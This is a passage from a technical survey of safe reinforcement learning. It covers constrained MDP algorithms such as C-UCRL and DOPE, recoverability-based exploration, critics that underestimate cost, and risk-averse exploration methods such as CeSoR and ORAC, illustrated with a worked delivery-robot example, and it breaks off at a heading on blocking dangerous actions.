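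Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on a small random CMDP in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard algorithm kept swinging above and below the limit, while theirs settled. Larger step sizes made the standard algorithm's swings faster but no smaller. The standard algorithm looked better when measured by weak regret. Müller and colleagues chose their own algorithm's step sizes by trial and error, because the ones in the theorem need very many episodes to show a benefit.

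Strong regret still allows cancellation within a single policy. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip has no violation by any measure in the table, but on average it has as many accidents as one that alternates. The strong measure matters most when the swings last for thousands of episodes, or when the operator might stop training at the wrong moment.

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, allow less cancellation by limiting the mean cost of each step and adding up every excess, so a step below the limit can't offset one above it. Their algorithm doesn't need a safe policy in advance, but it breaks the limit while learning. The total violation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt K$, and much more slowly if every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed margin.

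By contrast, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, let safe periods cancel out violations over an agent's whole lifetime. They study tasks that never reset, and they add the running total of violation to the state. The agent is penalized when this total rises above zero. After a long safe stretch the total is negative, so the agent can break the constraint for a while without penalty. Their bounds on lost reward and total violation have the best possible dependence on time, but the agent has to know the reward and cost functions in advance.

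### Pessimism about cost and optimism about reward

To stay within budget in every episode, an algorithm has to reject any policy that might exceed the budget, given the information it has so far. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, does this when the effects of actions on the state are known in advance but the rewards and costs are not. Their example is a Mars rover with a known model of how it drives but no map of the hazardous terrain.

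After $n$ visits to a state and action, the average observed cost is probably within a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ of the true mean. C-UCRL assumes that both cost and reward are at the top of their ranges, $\tilde c$ and $\tilde r$. It then solves a linear programme over the occupancy measure $y(s,a)$, here as a share of all steps:

$$\max_y \sum_{s,a}\tilde r(s,a)\,y(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\tilde c(s,a)\,y(s,a)\le d,$$

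where $y$ must be achievable by some policy. If the true costs lie within their ranges, any policy that meets the pessimistic limit also meets the real one. The optimistic rewards make little-known actions attractive, so the agent tries them as soon as the limit allows.

C-UCRL also keeps returning to a known safe policy, the *baseline*. Episode $k$ lasts $kh$ steps, and the baseline controls the first $h$. The baseline therefore controls roughly $\sqrt T$ of the first $T$ steps, and only these steps are certain to provide data on everything it does. As a result, the ranges shrink roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and the total lost reward can grow as $T^{3/4}$, which is Zheng and Ratliff's bound.

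Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, drop the assumption that the agent knows how its actions move it between states. Their algorithm works in episodes of $H$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. It runs the baseline, whose mean cost is $d_b$, for the first $K_0$ episodes. Before each later episode, it does the following (written here for an agent that maximises reward):

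1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past visits. Let $\beta$ be the uncertainty about the reward or cost of an action, and $\beta^p$ the total uncertainty about where it leads.
2. Raise each estimated cost to $\hat c + \beta + H\beta^p$.
3. Raise each estimated reward to $\hat r + \frac{3H}{d-d_b}\,\beta + \frac{H^2}{d-d_b}\,\beta^p$.
4. Solve a linear programme for the policy and the transition probabilities that together give the highest raised reward, with the total raised cost at most $d$ and the probabilities within their ranges.
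5. Run that policy for one episode.

Step 2 includes the factor $H$ because an action that leads somewhere unexpected could make every remaining step incur a cost of 1. In step 3, the bonus is larger when the baseline uses most of the budget, because pessimism then rules out more policies and the agent needs a stronger incentive to explore.

Step 4 looks dangerous, since the algorithm chooses whichever transition probabilities suit it best. But the term $H\beta^p$ in the cost is large enough to cover any increase in cost when the true probabilities replace the chosen ones. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within budget and the total lost reward is at most of order

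$$\frac{|S|\,H^3}{d-d_b}\sqrt{|A|\,K},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

DOPE was tested on small problems, including one where a wireless base station streams media to a device and can use its fast service only half the time. Each result averaged 20 runs, and the baseline used a fifth of the budget. DOPE never exceeded the budget in expectation, while an algorithm that was also optimistic about costs far exceeded it. OptPess-LP, an earlier safe algorithm that was optimistic about rewards but not about transitions, also stayed within budget, but it used the baseline for so long that it lost much more reward than DOPE.

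### How the permitted policies expand

The delivery robot example shows how quickly this kind of caution decreases with more data. Suppose route C is known to cost nothing and a trip on route A is known to cost between 0 and 100, but A's average cost is unknown. By Hoeffding's inequality, after $n$ trips on A the true mean is below the observed average plus $122/\sqrt n$ with 95% probability. The budget is 5, so the robot may take A on a share of trips equal to 5 divided by this upper bound. The table leaves out route B and assumes that the observed average is exactly 10.

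| Trips on A so far | Upper bound on A's mean cost | Permitted share of A | Mean reward | All trips so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0% | 4.30 | 0 |
| 25 | 34.5 | 14.5% | 4.87 | about 260 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 22.5% | 5.35 | about 660 |
| 400 | 16.1 | 31.0% | 5.86 | about 1,750 |
| 2,500 | 12.4 | 40.2% | 6.41 | about 7,400 |
| 10,000 | 11.2 | 44.5% | 6.67 | about 24,900 |
| Mean known exactly | 10 | 50.0% | 7.00 | – |

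The robot can try A on 5% of trips before it has any data, because the mean cost would then be 5 even if A were the worst possible route. Each trip on A narrows the range and allows more trips on A. Compared with a robot that knew the mean from the start, it has lost about 7,200 in total reward after 7,400 trips and about 14,600 after 24,900. The loss doubles while the number of trips more than triples, as a square-root bound would predict. The multiplier method that alternates between A and C loses no reward on average once it has begun alternating, so the robot's loss comes from staying within budget throughout. A real algorithm would lose more, because its ranges have to hold at every point in training and for every action at once.

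### Why the agent needs a safe policy to start from

If the robot doesn't know that C is safe, the upper bound is 100 for both routes and for every mixture of them. No policy has a bound within the limit of 5, so the linear programme has no solution, and the robot can't set out without risking a violation. García and Fernández argued that the agent needs some outside knowledge, and Müller and colleagues note that this holds for any algorithm in an unknown CMDP.

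DOPE therefore requires a baseline whose mean cost is known and strictly below the budget. Even then, the linear programme is not guaranteed to have a solution until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below $d$. If the robot relies on trips on C alone, this takes about 600 trips, because $122/\sqrt n$ has to fall to 5. If C had a mean cost of 4, the margin would have to fall to 1, which takes about 15,000 trips. In general, the number of trips grows with the inverse square of the unused budget, as does DOPE's initial period $K_0$, which is of order $|S|^2|A|H^4/(d-d_b)^2$.

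*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids a long initial period by running the baseline only when uncertainty about the baseline's own safety exceeds half the unused budget, $\xi$. The number of such episodes provably grows only with the logarithm of $K$. The method also works when there are too many states to list, provided that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in $m$ known features.

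The lost reward is then at most of order $\xi^{-1}\sqrt{m^5H^8K}$. The best earlier algorithm for this setting, which may exceed the budget during training, has a bound of $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$. The guarantee therefore multiplies the bound by $mH^2/\xi$, although the earlier algorithm's computation grows exponentially with $H$. Some dependence on $\xi$ is unavoidable, because even in a simpler problem with no states, a safe algorithm can't avoid a loss of order $1/\xi^2$. It is an open question whether the $\sqrt K$ term also has to grow as the unused budget shrinks.

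### Exploring only where return remains possible

A budget treats all harm as a quantity that can accumulate up to a limit. Some mistakes also end the exploration, such as driving down a slope that is too steep to climb back up. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. They observe that most exploration methods assume an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, which is false for a helicopter that has crashed.

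In their definition, an exploration policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $q$ if some return policy $\pi_r$ would bring the agent home with probability at least $q$ after a recall at a random time $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ q.$$

The outer expectation averages over the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities $P$. The agent must use the same return policy for every possible $P$, so if it knows that there is a way back but not whether it lies to the left or straight ahead, it may choose wrongly and get stuck.

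Listing safe states and actions isn't enough either. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

A third shortcut is to plan with the average transition probabilities. Suppose the robot can drive down a ramp and is 90% sure that its wheels can climb back up. Either every attempt to climb will succeed or every attempt will fail, so the chance of return is 90%. With the average probabilities, each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, so a robot that can keep trying would calculate that it is certain to return.

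Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average probabilities $\bar P$ but charge for uncertainty. Each action incurs a penalty equal to the expected amount by which its transition probabilities fall short of their averages:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min\big(0,\ P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

For an attempt on the ramp this comes to $-0.18$. Let $v$ be the estimated chance of return from the bottom. Then $v = -0.18 + 0.9 + 0.1v$, which gives $v=0.8$. The estimate is below the true 90%, so it is safe to rely on. But if the required level is 85%, a robot recalled at the bottom would have to skip a trip that is in fact acceptable.

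The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest estimated chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a CMDP for the best exploration policy under the stricter constraint, and repeats both calculations after every step. Moldovan and Abbeel used it on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, including a map of Martian terrain, where it explored better than methods that ignored safety. The agent must be able to learn about places before it visits them, for example by inferring from one slope how it would fare on another.

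Skalse and Abate used the ability to return to the start as an example of a requirement that no single reward can express in every environment. Here the agent uses its beliefs about its environment to judge whether it can return. But recoverability doesn't replace a cost budget, because a robot on route A can have accidents on one trip in ten and still get home every time. Zuo and colleagues cover both concerns by counting an action as safe only if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also offers a safe action.

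### Testing each policy against many possible environments

Most physical robots have continuous states, so they can't use a linear programme over a table. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent samples $M$ possible versions of the environment's dynamics. A policy is acceptable only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under every version. As data arrive, the algorithm adjusts each version to stay within the current confidence ranges.

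The guarantee depends on at least one version being within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. If the state has $m$ coordinates, this holds with probability $1-\delta$ when

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\big(1-e^{-m(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

Here $B$ limits how wrong the initial model can be, and $\varphi(\zeta)$ is larger when close matches are rarer. The required number of samples grows exponentially with $m$. With $B=2$, $\varphi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=5\%$, it is about 66,000 for two coordinates and 1.5 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. A looser match requires fewer samples but a larger reduction in the budget. The reduction also grows with the square of the episode length.

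Vignola and colleagues require each policy to pass through sufficiently uncertain situations, whereas earlier methods usually give the agent a bonus for exploring. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and training stops.

In simulation, the agent had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over five runs of each task, it stayed within budget throughout training and came close to the best possible return. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. In another test, a remote-controlled race car had to steer around tyres. This test used neural networks in place of the statistical model in the theorem. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and training began with recorded drives. Over three runs,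 the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within budget, while a version that relied on an average cost estimate had higher costs.

The theory assumes that the designer starts with a policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the initial model allows. The final policy is close to the best only among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies, so the agent may never find a better one if unsafe policies lie in between. "Safe" again refers to expected cost, so the guarantee doesn't rule out route A at a budget of 25.

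### Cost critics that guess too low

Most deep RL methods have no confidence ranges and rely on a cost critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that these critics tend to underestimate costs, and that this causes many constraint violations during training.

When an agent is over budget, it favors actions with low predicted cost, which tend to be those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 9. With five such actions, the lowest averages about 8.1. The critic then uses these low estimates to predict the cost of earlier actions, so the error spreads. The same selection effect makes a policy exploit errors in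 a learned cost model, but here the cost signal itself is accurate.

Gao and colleagues checked two common methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, which is a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier. They compared the critics' predictions during training with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low across several tasks.

Their remedy, MICE, stores states in which the agent has recently incurred a cost. It adds a cost to any new state that resembles its ten nearest neighbours in this memory, and adjusts that added cost according to the critic's latest error. They tested MICE on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with a cost budget of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. MICE had fewer violations than the other methods and similar or better returns. On the locomotion tasks, its average cost stayed within budget throughout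 training. Adding a fixed amount to the predicted cost worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement.

The memory contains only harms that have already happened, so MICE makes a repeat less likely but doesn't prevent the first one. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing data where unsafe experience is impractical to collect. They also prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget, but it is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical limit of 0.01 on how much the policy can change, the allowed excess is about 1,400 times the largest average change in predicted cost at any state, minus the extra cost. If that change is 0.1, the policy could be 140 over a budget of 25.

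Feng (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, instead attributes training-time violations to updates that increase reward as far as the constraint seems to allow. These updates push the policy to the edge of the budget, where a small error in the estimated cost is enough to exceed it. Feng's algorithm gives more weight to the constraint when a violation looks likely, and it reduced violations by up to 99% compared with other methods while performing about as well. The two explanations are compatible, because underestimating the cost is most harmful when the policy has no margin.

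### When the cost signal is wrong

All these budget guarantees depend on the cost signal measuring the right harm. Vignola and colleagues assume that the agent can calculate the cost of any state and action, and MICE stores a state only if the environment returns a cost there.

Like HC-RLHF's margin, the confidence ranges in C-UCRL and DOPE shrink as data accumulate, even if the signal is systematically wrong. If the delivery robot again records accidents on route A at 80 instead of 100, its recorded mean cost is 2 too low. The cautious robot from the table is safe at first because its margin of $122/\sqrt n$ is larger than this error. After about 3,700 trips on A, the margin falls below 2, and the robot exceeds its true budget in every later episode.

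## How risk aversion can hold back exploration

Caution limits the harm an agent does while learning, but it can also stop the agent from ever finding the best safe policy. Suppose the delivery robot knows route C and has never tried route B. In the robot's model, B has the same cost on every trip, equally likely to be 15 or 60, so a single trip would reveal which. If the robot counts this uncertainty as risk, the CVaR of B's cost at 10% is 60, far over the limit of 25. The robot therefore always takes C and earns 4 per trip, even if B would have earned 8 at a cost of 15.

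### Treating ignorance as risk

More data would remove the robot's uncertainty about route B but would not prevent the accidents on route A. A sensible risk-averse robot would therefore avoid A and investigate B, whereas one that penalises all uncertainty alike avoids both. Some pessimistic reward models lower an option's score wherever the members of an ensemble disagree, which also discourages exploration of options like B if the agent has to collect its own data.

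Risk aversion also makes the agent's overestimates of cost harder to correct than its underestimates. The robot corrects an underestimate when it takes the route, but if it overestimates a route's cost, it stays away and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like this failure in a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one. Agents trained with WCSAC, Yang's tail-constrained method, sometimes took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think the agents had overestimated the cost of the long path.

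### Learning from one episode in twenty

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return usually learns only from its worst episodes. The standard policy gradient runs $N$ episodes, finds the return $q$ that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$, and changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R_i\le q]\,(R_i-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $\xi_i$. With 400 episodes and $\alpha$ at 5%, this update ignores 380 of them. (An agent with a tail limit on cost loses less, because it still learns about reward from every episode.)

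No algorithm can fully avoid the slower learning that risk aversion causes. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) shows this with two slot machines that each pay 1 or nothing. CVaR here is the average payoff over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of plays. The first machine fails with probability $\alpha$, so its CVaR is 0. The second fails with probability $\alpha-\varepsilon$, so its CVaR is $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Telling the machines apart takes about $\alpha/\varepsilon^2$ plays. If $\Delta=\varepsilon/\alpha$ is the difference in CVaR, that is $1/(\alpha\Delta^2)$ plays, while detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two mean payoffs takes at most about $1/\Delta^2$.

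For an MDP with returns between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the regret of any algorithm over $K$ episodes can be as large as order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|K}{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=5\%$, reaching a given average loss therefore takes 20 times as many episodes as for an ordinary mean. Their own algorithm matched this rate only when returns varied smoothly, which rules out lumpy outcomes like the accidents on route A. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that the same algorithm achieves it for any distribution of returns. But the bound has other terms that grow as $1/\alpha$, and they can dominate until $K$ exceeds about $|S|^2|A|^2H^4/\alpha^2$, where $H$ is the episode length. With 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and $\alpha$ at 5%, that is 3.6 billion episodes.

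### Steeper prices for other risk measures

Entropic risk, $\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ with $\beta<0$, weights bad outcomes exponentially. Hahami and colleagues' formula for pessimistic rewards has the same form, with $\tau=1/|\beta|$. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued that regret under entropic risk must grow exponentially with $|\beta|$ and the episode length. Liang and Luo (2022) corrected this lower bound in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* and proved a tighter one for risk-seeking agents. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) gave an exponential bound for risk-averse agents.

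Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, found how many episodes an agent needs to come within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. In the hardest problems the number is of order

$$\frac{|S||A|H\,e^{|\beta|G}}{\beta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $G$ is the largest possible return, and their algorithm matches this apart from logarithmic factors. With $G=10$, the requirement is about 6 times that of an ordinary mean at $|\beta|=0.5$ and 220 times at $|\beta|=1$. The difficulty comes from failures so rare that the agent hardly ever sees one, yet so heavily weighted that they decide which policy is best. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2026) finds a similar exponential for tasks with no fixed end, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $G$.

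Risk aversion can also make exploration harder under nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure at every step. According to *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the unavoidable regret can grow as the hardest state to reach becomes even harder to reach, because a highly risk-averse agent has to explore that state to know how bad it is. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) give an algorithm for which a number of samples proportional to $1/\alpha^2$ is enough.

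All the lower bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size, so a particular task may be much easier.

### When all the worst episodes look alike

Suppose an untrained delivery robot runs out of time on 30% of its trips and gets a return of 0 on each of them. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the worst tenth of its trips are all timeouts, so $q$ is 0 in the policy gradient. Each timeout then contributes $R_i-q=0$, and the successful deliveries contribute nothing because they lie outside the tail. The update is therefore zero, and the robot can't learn from it that delivering a parcel is better than running out of time.

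Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *blindness to success*, the term used earlier for cautious planners that stayed near their starting point. They prove that if the worst share $b$ of episodes all have the same return and $b$ is greater than $\alpha$, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates is at most $n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per batch. For $b=25\%$, $\alpha=5\%$ and batches of 400, the chance is below one in ten million after a million updates. Larger batches lower the bound further because a batch is then less likely to contain too few bad episodes to fill the tail.

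This problem occurred in experiments on the Guarded Maze, where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a guard post, which is occupied in 20% of episodes, and the guard then takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The short path has a higher average return than the long path but a lower CVaR at 5%. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes all had a return of exactly −32 because the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. Starting from a policy trained to maximize the average return didn't help, because that policy already tended to take the short path.

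### Practising on hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts with ordinary RL and becomes more risk-averse as training proceeds. To keep the agent from settling on the risky path in the meantime, it also makes difficult conditions more common. Each of the $M$ updates has four steps:

1. Draw the conditions for a batch of episodes, such as whether a guard is present. A fifth come from their real distribution and the rest from an adjustable sampler.
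2. Run the policy, and weight each sampled episode by how common its conditions really are relative to how often the sampler draws them.
3. Refit the sampler to the conditions of the worst episodes, so that it draws similar ones more often.
4. Update the policy on the worst fraction $\alpha'$ of episodes, where at update $m$

$$\alpha'=\max\Big(\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\Big).$$

The fraction $\alpha'$ falls from nearly 1 to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training, so the learner trains on successful episodes early on. The weights in step 2 correct for the changed frequency of conditions. If the sampler makes guards three times as common, each episode with a guard counts a third as much. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the tail would cut the gradient's variance by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, which would make up for the discarded data. A real sampler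 achieves only part of this reduction.

In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path. Training with the gradual schedule alone led to the short path, and training with the sampler alone overlooked successful episodes as much as the standard method did.

The second test was a driving game in which the agent had to follow an erratic car. The car ahead braked hard in only about 4% of episodes. Because $\alpha$ was 1%, the tail of a 400-episode batch contained just four episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the driving cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary RL, even on CVaR.

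In a third test, the agent rented computer servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR method rented eight servers at all times, while CeSoR usually rented five and added more when demand surged.

CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides. A company testing cars can also choose when and where they drive, but not when a pedestrian steps into the road.

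### Optimism about the return distribution

CeSoR makes better use of bad episodes but doesn't direct the agent towards actions it knows little about. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, do this by assuming that unfamiliar actions have better tails than the data suggest. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the estimated probability that an action's return is at most $x$, and let $n$ be the number of times the agent has tried the action. They replace the estimate with

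$$\tilde F(x)=\Big(\hat F(x)-\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\Big)^+ \qquad\text{for } x<V_{\max},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $c$ sets the degree of optimism. This takes a probability of $c/\sqrt n$ away from the worst outcomes and gives it to $V_{\max}$.

Suppose four trips on a new route have returned 2, 6, 6 and 8, the maximum is 10, and $c=0.5$. The shift is 0.25, which turns the 2 into a 10. The CVaR at 25% rises from 2 to 6, so the robot has a reason to try the route again. After 100 trips with the same proportions, the shift is only 0.05 and the optimistic CVaR is 2.8. A route with a genuinely bad tail therefore becomes unattractive after enough trips.

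The algorithm stores a distribution of returns for every state and action. After each step, it applies the shift to the distributions for the next state, picks the action with the highest optimistic CVaR, and uses that action's distribution to update the one for the previous state and action. When there are too many states to count visits to each, it uses a separate model to estimate $n$ from how similar a state is to those already visited.

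Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy in a finite MDP, a large enough $c$ makes the estimates optimistic at every risk level at once. The proof does not cover an agent that is also improving its policy. Their policy also ignores the return collected so far, so it may not achieve the best CVaR for the whole episode.

With $\alpha$ at 25%, the method learned good policies faster than randomly exploring agents in a machine replacement problem and a simulator of HIV treatment. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it matched or beat them on three patients after tuning on a fourth.

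### Exploring with a separate policy

McCarthy and colleagues use optimistic exploration in problems that limit the tail of the cost distribution. Their algorithm, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), extends WCSAC by adding a separate policy for collecting data. The *target policy*, which is the final product, is risk-averse and learns as in WCSAC. The *exploration policy* collects the data, shifting the target policy's actions towards those that might turn out better than expected.

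ORAC measures what it doesn't know by the disagreement between critics. It has two reward critics, whose predictions have mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and several cost critics, which each predict the quantiles of future cost. For quantile $j$, the cost critics' predictions have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The optimistic estimates are

$$\hat Q=\mu_R+\beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad \hat q_j=\mu_j-\beta_C\,\sigma_j,$$

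and the average of the highest fraction $\alpha$ of the $\hat q_j$ gives an optimistic CVaR of cost, $\hat C_\alpha$.

This treats the two sources of uncertainty differently. Suppose one critic estimates that route B costs 15 on every trip, and another estimates 45. Their mean is 30, so the target policy rejects B under a limit of 25. With $\beta_C=1$ the optimistic estimate is 15, so the exploration policy tries B. On route A, critics with enough data agree that the worst tenth of trips cost 100, so the optimistic estimate is also 100.

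At each step, ORAC adjusts the learned multiplier $\lambda$ to

$$\bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\hat C_\alpha-d\big).$$

If the target policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_T$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the exploration policy uses the same covariance with the mean

$$\mu_E=\mu_T+\delta\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}}, \qquad g=\nabla_a\big[\hat Q-\bar\lambda\,\hat C_\alpha\big]_{a=\mu_T}.$$

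For a one-dimensional action, this moves the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations in the promising direction. In the experiments $\delta$ started at 4 and fell to 0, so the two policies were identical by the end. One weakness is that the formula for $\bar\lambda$ adds a cost to a Lagrange multiplier, which has different units, so the amount of exploration depends on the units chosen for cost.

McCarthy and colleagues first used a version of the Guarded Maze with a cost budget of 5 and $\alpha$ at 5%. The short path cost 2, or 20 if a guard was present, and the long path always cost 4. The environment included a small bonus to encourage exploration of the long path. When guards appeared in 15% of episodes, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. When guards appeared in 10%, ORAC found it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost, always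 took the short path.

ORAC also needed fewer training steps on average, but that average includes each failed run as 500,000 steps. With guards at 15%, WCSAC's six successful runs averaged about 180,000 steps, against 230,000 for ORAC, so optimism made success more likely there but did not speed it up.

The other tests were two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and CityLearn, in which an agent manages a building's energy and must prepare for random power cuts. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the tail cost measured at the $\alpha$ used in training.

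| Task | α | Budget | WCSAC: return | WCSAC: tail cost | ORAC: return | ORAC: tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn | 5% | 720 | −1,418 | 700 | −1,299 | 703 |

SAC-Lagrangian had higher returns on every task, but its tail costs were far over budget, such as 25.4 on PointGoal1 at 50%. ORAC's advantage over WCSAC is clearer on CityLearn than on the navigation tasks, where it is small and the differences in return are within the variation between runs.

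A change to how WCSAC estimates CVaR mattered more. For these three environments, McCarthy and colleagues replaced its direct estimate with the version that uses a threshold $w$. In a separate five-run comparison on PointButton1, this cut WCSAC's tail cost at 50% from 25.8 to 13.0. ORAC's optimism also needed tuning. On the same task, its tail cost was 9.6 with $\beta_C=1$ but 14.3 with $\beta_C=0.5$. Some tasks may not need optimism, since Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation, OQ-SAC, remained tail-safe on two locomotion tasks without any optimistic shift.

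### The harm done while exploring

An optimistic policy takes risks during exploration that the final policy learns to avoid. When the delivery robot tries B for the first time, it has a 50% chance of a trip with a cost of 60, which is 35 over the limit. Its final policy will be within the limit whatever it finds, so a report on that policy alone would show no violation. The report also has to include the cost of the exploratory trips, as Ray and colleagues recommend for constrained algorithms in general.

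McCarthy and colleagues don't report how much harm ORAC caused during training. They state that ORAC is meant to produce a safe policy at deployment and doesn't guarantee safe exploration. Their training curves come from separate evaluation runs, not from the episodes in which the agent collected its training data, so it is unclear whether ORAC caused more harm than WCSAC while learning its better policies.

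Greenberg and colleagues' main comparisons also measure test performance, leaving out accidents during training. That omission hardly matters in a simulator, but CeSoR seeks out bad conditions on purpose. If an operator sent the delivery robot down route A mainly on icy days, and half of its trips ended in accidents instead of a tenth, the robot would both cause and learn from five times as many accidents.

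Keramati and colleagues report harm during training in the diabetes simulator. They counted the episodes in which a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low.

| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism roughly halved the harm, and Keramati and colleagues suggest this is because the agent found a safe policy sooner. But they compared it with an agent that sometimes chose doses at random, so the result doesn't show that optimism is safer than a cautious way of exploring. They recommend their method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

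A regret bound cannot replace these measurements because it limits only the total shortfall, although Wang and colleagues describe low CVaR regret as a guarantee of safe exploration. For 10 states, 3 actions and $\alpha$ at 5%, a regret of $\sqrt{|S||A|K/\alpha}$ over 10,000 episodes is about 2,450. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, a regret of that size leaves room for disaster in nearly a quarter of the episodes.

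Much of the danger comes from ORAC's optimism about cost, which algorithms such as DOPE avoid. This optimism lets ORAC correct an overestimated cost, but outside a simulator it can do so only by taking actions that are too dangerous according to its own average estimate.

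## Learning the objective without visiting dangerous states

Algorithms that limit harm during training need a cost signal, and the ones described so far mostly get it from the environment. If nobody can write down the cost function, the agent has to learn it from people, and a learned cost model needs examples of harm. This is a minor problem for a chatbot, because Dai and colleagues could show crowdworkers harmful responses without anybody acting on them. The delivery robot would have to have accidents to collect examples of them, so it must explore to learn what is dangerous, but it can't explore safely until it knows.

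Solutions to this circular problem replace the agent's experience with human knowledge. They differ in what people must supply and how close the agent must come to harm.

| Method | What people supply | What the agent has to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Constant supervision early in training | It attempts dangerous actions, and a missed one does harm |
| Demonstrations | Examples of safe behaviour | Nothing at first, but it may misjudge whatever the examples leave out |
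| Labels on imagined behaviour | Safe exploration, then labels | Nothing during labelling, but it may later meet dangers that nobody imagined |
| Restricted environment | A place to train without the dangerous parts | Any harm still possible inside, and the chance of getting out |

### Blocking dangerous actions

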